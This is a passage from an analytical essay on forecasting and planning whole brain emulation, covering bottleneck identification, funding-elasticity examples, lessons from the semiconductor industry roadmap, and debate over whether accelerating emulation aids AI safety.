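The estimate for learning how neurons work is weaker, because nobody knows how many measurements it would take. According to the memo, a million measurements would cost about $100 million and a hundred million would cost $5–10 billion, and it's unclear whether this work or the scan would be the bottleneck. The estimate also relies on cells grown in dishes, which may not behave like cells in a brain.

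The memo's claim that physical work would take this long also depends on a superintelligent AI not finding a fundamentally better way to scan. The supporting argument is that the information is spread throughout the brain in features about 15 nanometres across, and that no known method could extract it from a living brain without damage. This is a serious physical argument, but the author admits to not having looked very hard for alternatives. Gwern warns about this kind of judgment, and a superintelligent AI would presumably be much better than people at finding other ways to scan.

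The memo's approach is useful even if its numbers are wrong. A forecaster who expects AI to help should give each step its own speed-up, depending on whether the step mostly needs calculation, more machines, or time for cells and chemicals to change. Applying the same speed-up to every branch would keep the branches in the same order, and their order is what uneven acceleration is most likely to change.

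### Where the rule holds well

The rule is most reliable when every plausible route needs the slow prerequisite and more money can't speed it up much. The required level should be known well enough that a reasonable correction wouldn't make another branch the slowest. It also helps if somebody has built a smaller version with the same parts, because that would probably have revealed any serious prerequisite the forecast had missed. Long forecasts are riskier on all these counts, since they leave more time for new routes, new money and new discoveries.

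Mapping a mouse brain meets several of these conditions. The target is clear, and researchers have already mapped a fly's brain with the same general methods. But proofreading is improving quickly as people work on it, so its past trend is a poor guide to when a mouse map will be finished.

Every practical route to a human emulation seems to require inferring function from structure, and money may not speed that up much, which supports treating it as the likely bottleneck. There is much less support for any particular date, because the required level of detail is unknown and nobody has emulated even a worm.

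## Planning before the bottleneck binds

Alstott argues for finding the bottleneck because researchers who know which technology it is can put their effort where it will immediately affect the date of emulation. Work on a branch with slack, meaning one that can run late without delaying the target, doesn't change that date.

He also thinks it is useful to find the bottleneck early. Suppose the slowest branch needs 30 more years, and extra money would double its pace. The money saves 15 years if it arrives now, 10 if it arrives in ten years and 5 if it arrives in twenty. Each year a funder spends on the wrong branch therefore delays completion by half a year.

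The next slowest branch limits these savings, so a planner also needs to know which branches come second and third.

Alstott's advice is for people who care mainly about the date. Work on the other branches, such as mapping a mouse brain, can be worth doing even if emulation then has to wait for something else. Sandberg and Bostrom expect that even a database of a brain's parts, with the shape of each neuron and the type of each synapse, would help neuroscientists the way genome databases help cell biologists. They also expect demand for realistic virtual animals, on which medical researchers could test ideas more cheaply.

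### A planning procedure

1. Rank the branches by how much each one delays the target on average.
2. Work out the latest safe starting date for each branch.
3. Estimate how many years an extra dollar would save on each.
4. Pay for cheap experiments that would show which branch is critical.
5. Decide in advance which results would change the plan.

For the first step, the planner simulates the whole map, then simulates it again with one branch ready from the start. The difference between the two average completion dates is the delay that this branch causes, which can be much shorter than the time the branch takes. If two branches will both take exactly 30 years, removing either one saves nothing, because the other still takes 30. The planner should also try removing branches in pairs for this reason.

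The latest starting date for a branch is the date the project needs it minus the time it takes. If researchers expect to infer function from structure by 2055, and a wiring map will take 18 years, the mapping can start as late as 2037. If the 18-year estimate has a standard deviation of 5 years and the planner wants a 90% chance of finishing on time, the mapping should start about six years earlier, in 2030. An earlier start costs more, because microscopes and tracing software keep getting cheaper. But if researchers succeed at inference before 2055, a project that waited would not have its map ready.

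The third step depends on what Sandberg and Bostrom call *funding elasticity*, or how strongly progress responds to money. One simple way to express it is to assume that the time a branch takes is proportional to

(budget)^(−e).

Doubling the budget halves the time if e is 1, but cuts it by only 13% if e is 0.2. Sandberg and Bostrom give no such numbers, but on their view e would be high for scanning throughput and computing power. It would be much lower for understanding of neuroscience, because twice as many laboratories won't necessarily make a discovery in half the time.

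### When the slowest branch is the wrong one to fund

As an invented example, suppose emulation needs only scanning and inference. Scanning will take 30 years. Inference has a 40% chance of taking 20 years and a 60% chance of taking 40, so it takes 32 years on average and is more likely than scanning to be the bottleneck. Emulation arrives in year 30 if inference takes 20 years and in year 40 if it takes 40, or in year 36 on average.

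A funder has $100 million. Spending it on inference saves one year, whether inference is quick or slow. Spending it on scanning saves eight years, a second $100 million saves four more, and a third saves two. The next table shows how much sooner emulation arrives on average, assuming all the earlier money went to scanning.

| Next $100 million | Spent on scanning | Spent on inference |
|---|---|---|
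| First | 3.2 years | 0.6 years |
| Second | 0.8 years | 0.6 years |
| Third | 0 years | 1 year |

The first $100 million does five times as much good in scanning as in inference, even though scanning is the last prerequisite to be finished only 40% of the time. By the third $100 million, scanning takes 18 years and is never the last to be finished, so spending more on it doesn't help and inference becomes the better choice.

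An experiment that showed in advance whether inference would be quick or slow could improve this decision. The funder would spend the first $100 million on scanning if inference would be quick, saving eight years, and on inference if it would be slow, saving one. The average saving would rise from 3.2 years to 3.8. That gain of 0.6 years is as much as the funder would get, on average, by spending $100 million on inference without the experiment. The result could also change when scanning starts, because if inference will take 40 years, the project can put off scanning for a decade without finishing any later.

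The experiment has to be reliable, though. If it gives the right answer 80% of the time, a result of "slow" still leaves a 14% chance that inference is quick. Funding scanning would then save an average of 1.1 years, compared with 0.9 for funding inference. The experiment would have no value for this decision because the funder would choose scanning whatever the result.

### Experiments and warning signs

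Sandberg and Bostrom borrow a rule that the writer Nick Szabo calls *falsifiable design*. Anyone who proposes a technology that doesn't exist yet should list its untested assumptions, along with experiments that would reduce the uncertainty about each.

For brain emulation, they suggest a test on a piece of nervous system whose function researchers already know. One team would image it, and others would try to infer its function from the images. If the others fail, the project needs another kind of scan, and it is much better to learn this before imaging a whole brain. The retina looks like a good candidate because it is easy to reach, fairly well understood and not too complex. To find out how much detail an emulation needs, researchers could emulate one small system at several levels of detail and see which versions behave like the original.

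A planner should write down the warning signs before the results come in, because a bad result is easy to explain away afterwards. These three signs would change the ranking of branches for emulation.

| Result | What the planner should do |
|---|---|
| Adding a zebrafish's own wiring to a model hardly improves predictions of its brain activity | Move money from larger wiring maps to molecular data and experiments on living neurons |
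| Savings in proofreading that laboratories found in small samples disappear in a whole mouse brain | Treat wiring as a possible bottleneck again |
| Models with simple neurons fail where more detailed ones succeed | Raise the computing requirement and recalculate the hardware date |

### The semiconductor roadmap

The semiconductor industry has planned this way on a much larger scale. American companies began a joint roadmap in 1992, and companies from Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan joined in 1998. The *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (2001), or ITRS, drew on 839 experts in twelve working groups, more people than work directly on brain emulation.

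The roadmap's tables list what the industry would have to achieve to keep shrinking the parts of a chip, year by year up to 2007 and then for 2010, 2013 and 2016. The colour of each entry shows how close the industry is to a solution:

- White means that engineers have a solution they can manufacture and are already optimising it.
- Yellow means that they know of one.
- Red means that they don't.

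People in the industry called the red entries the "Red Brick Wall". The 2001 edition says that some readers wrongly treated every number as certain to happen, whatever its colour. It divides the red entries into those the industry will probably meet, perhaps late, and those it never will, either because a workaround makes them irrelevant or because progress ends. It also avoids endorsing particular solutions, to avoid discouraging other ideas.

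The 1999 edition of the roadmap put the wall at 2005 or sooner. Two years later, the forecast was that it could come as early as 2003, because the industry was approaching it faster. In *Future IC fabrication rests on solutions to circuit and device scaling issues*, Zeitzoff, Murto and Huff compare the two editions' plans for the gate, the part of a transistor that switches the current on and off. The projected gate length for 2005 was 65 nanometres in the 1999 edition and 32 in the 2001 edition.

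One of the problems was the insulating layer beneath the gate. Manufacturers had made this layer of silicon dioxide thinner with each generation, and by 2001 it was less than 2 nanometres thick, so thin that electrons leaked through it. According to *IEDM 1999 focused on CMOS solutions* (Burggraaf, 2000), the 1999 roadmap warned that layers of 1.0 to 1.5 nanometres would be a problem, possibly from 2005. The 2001 edition said that low-power chips might need a new insulator by about 2005, and that the gate material would also have to change.

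The solution was a material with a higher *dielectric constant*, κ. The gate's control over the current depends on κ divided by the layer's thickness. If κ is six times that of silicon dioxide, a 6-nanometre layer works as well as 1 nanometre of the old material and leaks far less.

Intel (2003) announced in a press release that it had identified suitable materials for both the insulator and the gate. *Engineers Achieve Breakthroughs Enabling Implementation of High-k Dielectrics* (2005) reports that SEMATECH, the industry's research consortium, had made a version that met the roadmap's specifications for a coming generation of chips. In *The High-k Solution*, published in IEEE Spectrum, Bohr, Chau and colleagues (2007) describe how Intel prepared to sell processors with the new transistors before the end of 2007. They call the change the first big redesign of such transistors since the late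 1960s, and recall that the search for gate materials was full of dead ends.

The roadmap was right about the problem and the need to change both materials, but less accurate about the details. Intel's new transistors came two years after the date in the roadmap and went into fast processors for personal computers, whereas the forecast in the roadmap was that low-power chips would drive the change. Meanwhile, manufacturers had made the old insulator usable for longer by adding nitrogen to it.

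It is harder to say how much the roadmap helped, because serious research on alternative insulators began around 1995, before the 1999 warning. The roadmap gave companies a shared deadline, but they competed to meet it and kept part of the work to themselves. Physics Today's *Semiconductor industry switches to hafnium based transistors* notes that manufacturers were still hiding their exact recipes.

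In *Economic Impacts of International R&D Coordination*, Flamm (2009) looks at the roadmap's effect on the whole industry. In 1992 SEMATECH set out to shorten the time between generations of chips from three years to two. The roadmap let chip makers and their suppliers agree on when each part of the next generation had to be ready, and do extra research on likely "showstoppers". The 1994 edition still assumed three-year steps, but the next generation arrived a year early, and the 1997 edition adopted two-year steps.

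The quality-adjusted price of microprocessors fell about 40% a year from 1991 to 1995 and 62% a year from 1995 to 1999. Flamm attributes roughly half of the late-1990s decline to cheaper manufacturing, and between a sixth and a third of that half, or about 8–17% of the whole decline, to the faster schedule. He thinks this understates the effect of better manufacturing, because smaller parts also made chips faster.

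The roadmap's share must be smaller, because Flamm says growing competition also sped up the schedule. *Technological innovation in the semiconductor industry* (Schaller, 2001) similarly describes the roadmap as one important element of a broader industrial arrangement. There was no other semiconductor industry that lacked a roadmap and could serve as a comparison. Flamm also discloses that, as an official, he helped devise the policy that opened SEMATECH to foreign companies. On this evidence, the roadmap probably helped, but nobody has measured by how much.

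Removing one bottleneck also exposed others. In 2003 and 2004 microprocessors ran into limits on power and heat, and their speed began to grow more slowly. Manufacturers responded by putting several processors on one chip, which made it harder to write software that used them all.

Brain emulation lacks much of what made the semiconductor roadmap work. Chip makers had customers for every generation, and a company that fell behind schedule could lose them to its rivals. Flamm notes that repeated calls to slow the schedule failed for this reason. A laboratory that misses a date on a brain emulation roadmap loses very little. Chip makers also repeated a familiar kind of step every two or three years, while emulation needs at least one discovery that nobody knows how to schedule.

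### What people have tried for brain emulation

Zanichelli and colleagues propose a two-part strategy. First, researchers would measure activity, wiring and molecules in the same individual worms, zebrafish larvae and flies, and use the data to find out which details an emulation needs. Second, they would develop technology for mammals, including cheaper wiring maps, methods for inferring function from structure, and computers with enough memory and fast enough connections.

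This fits the procedure above rather well. Work on small animals is a relatively cheap way to learn which branch is critical, and success would help justify the much larger cost of work on a mammal. The second part spreads money over several branches, which is sensible while their order is uncertain. The group has also published a budget calculator that lets others change the assumptions and see what a project would cost.

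Zanichelli and colleagues think that academic laboratories can't do all of this alone, because the work involves a lot of engineering and the parts have to fit together. Schons complains that it is currently siloed in separate laboratories. The report therefore recommends specialised startups and *focused research organisations*. The latter are non-profits in which a full-time team spends a few years building one tool or dataset, usually one too big for a university laboratory and not profitable enough for a company.

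E11 Bio, which developed the protein barcodes for telling neurons apart, is such an organisation. It chose to work on proofreading, which was slow and expensive, and its early results are promising. But one example can't show that this kind of organisation works better than others. PATHFINDER, which addresses the same problem, came from Google. Large coordinated projects can also disappoint, as a respondent to *Futures with Digital Minds* said of the Human Brain Project.

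Public maps are a cheaper way to direct effort. Foresight Institute says its tech trees show grantmakers which areas are "ripe for acceleration". Its description of the project lists the chief executives of E11 Bio and of Convergent Research, which launches focused research organisations, so at least some of the people who could act on the maps know about them. But the description doesn't mention any grant that followed, so it is only weak evidence that the maps have influenced funding.

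### Whether to relieve the bottleneck at all

Some people want to speed up emulation because they think it could make advanced AI safer. Foresight Institute describes emulation as a way to create software intelligence that shares human values because it comes from human brains. The institute held its 2023 workshop partly to find out which approaches coordination could speed up. Accelerating emulation for safety is a form of *differential technology development*, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. The memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* adds the hope that emulations could supply large amounts of trusted human thinking during a critical period.

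The main objection is that partial progress could do harm. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts that a finished human emulation would be very helpful but argues that solving 5% to 95% of the problems would be quite bad, because AI developers could use the partial results. It also argues that a research programme is much more likely to end up in that range than to finish. Sandberg and Bostrom had noted in 2008 that partial success could help AI, for example if researchers learned to simulate the cortex's circuits and learning rules efficiently.

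Another post, *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective*, takes the objection seriously but still favours faster wiring maps. Its author had long thought it desirable but unrealistic to get emulation before *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. The author expected researchers working on emulation to learn how the brain learns, and somebody to use this knowledge to build a brain-like AI first. Faster mapping might help by supplying the data for an emulation before anyone understands the brain well enough to build such an AI.

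Carboncopies, a group that promotes emulation, suggests that progress in AI may come to depend on insights from the human brain, and presents this as a reason to work on emulation now. The critics predict something similar but consider it a danger.

The objection applies more to research on the rules for synaptic change, which are learning rules, than to mapping dead tissue, which doesn't directly show how a brain learns. Those rules, and the inference of function from structure, are also the most likely bottleneck for a human emulation. Following Alstott's advice would therefore mean funding the work that seems most useful to AI developers, and a funder who avoided that work would probably do little to bring emulation closer.

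How much this matters depends on whether AI developers need the brain's methods. AI has advanced a long way with little detailed data about brains, so partial results might add little. But some respondents to *Futures with Digital Minds* expect emulation, if it ever comes, to arrive after AGI. If they are right, a finished emulation would come too late to make the first AGI safer, and only the partial results could affect it.
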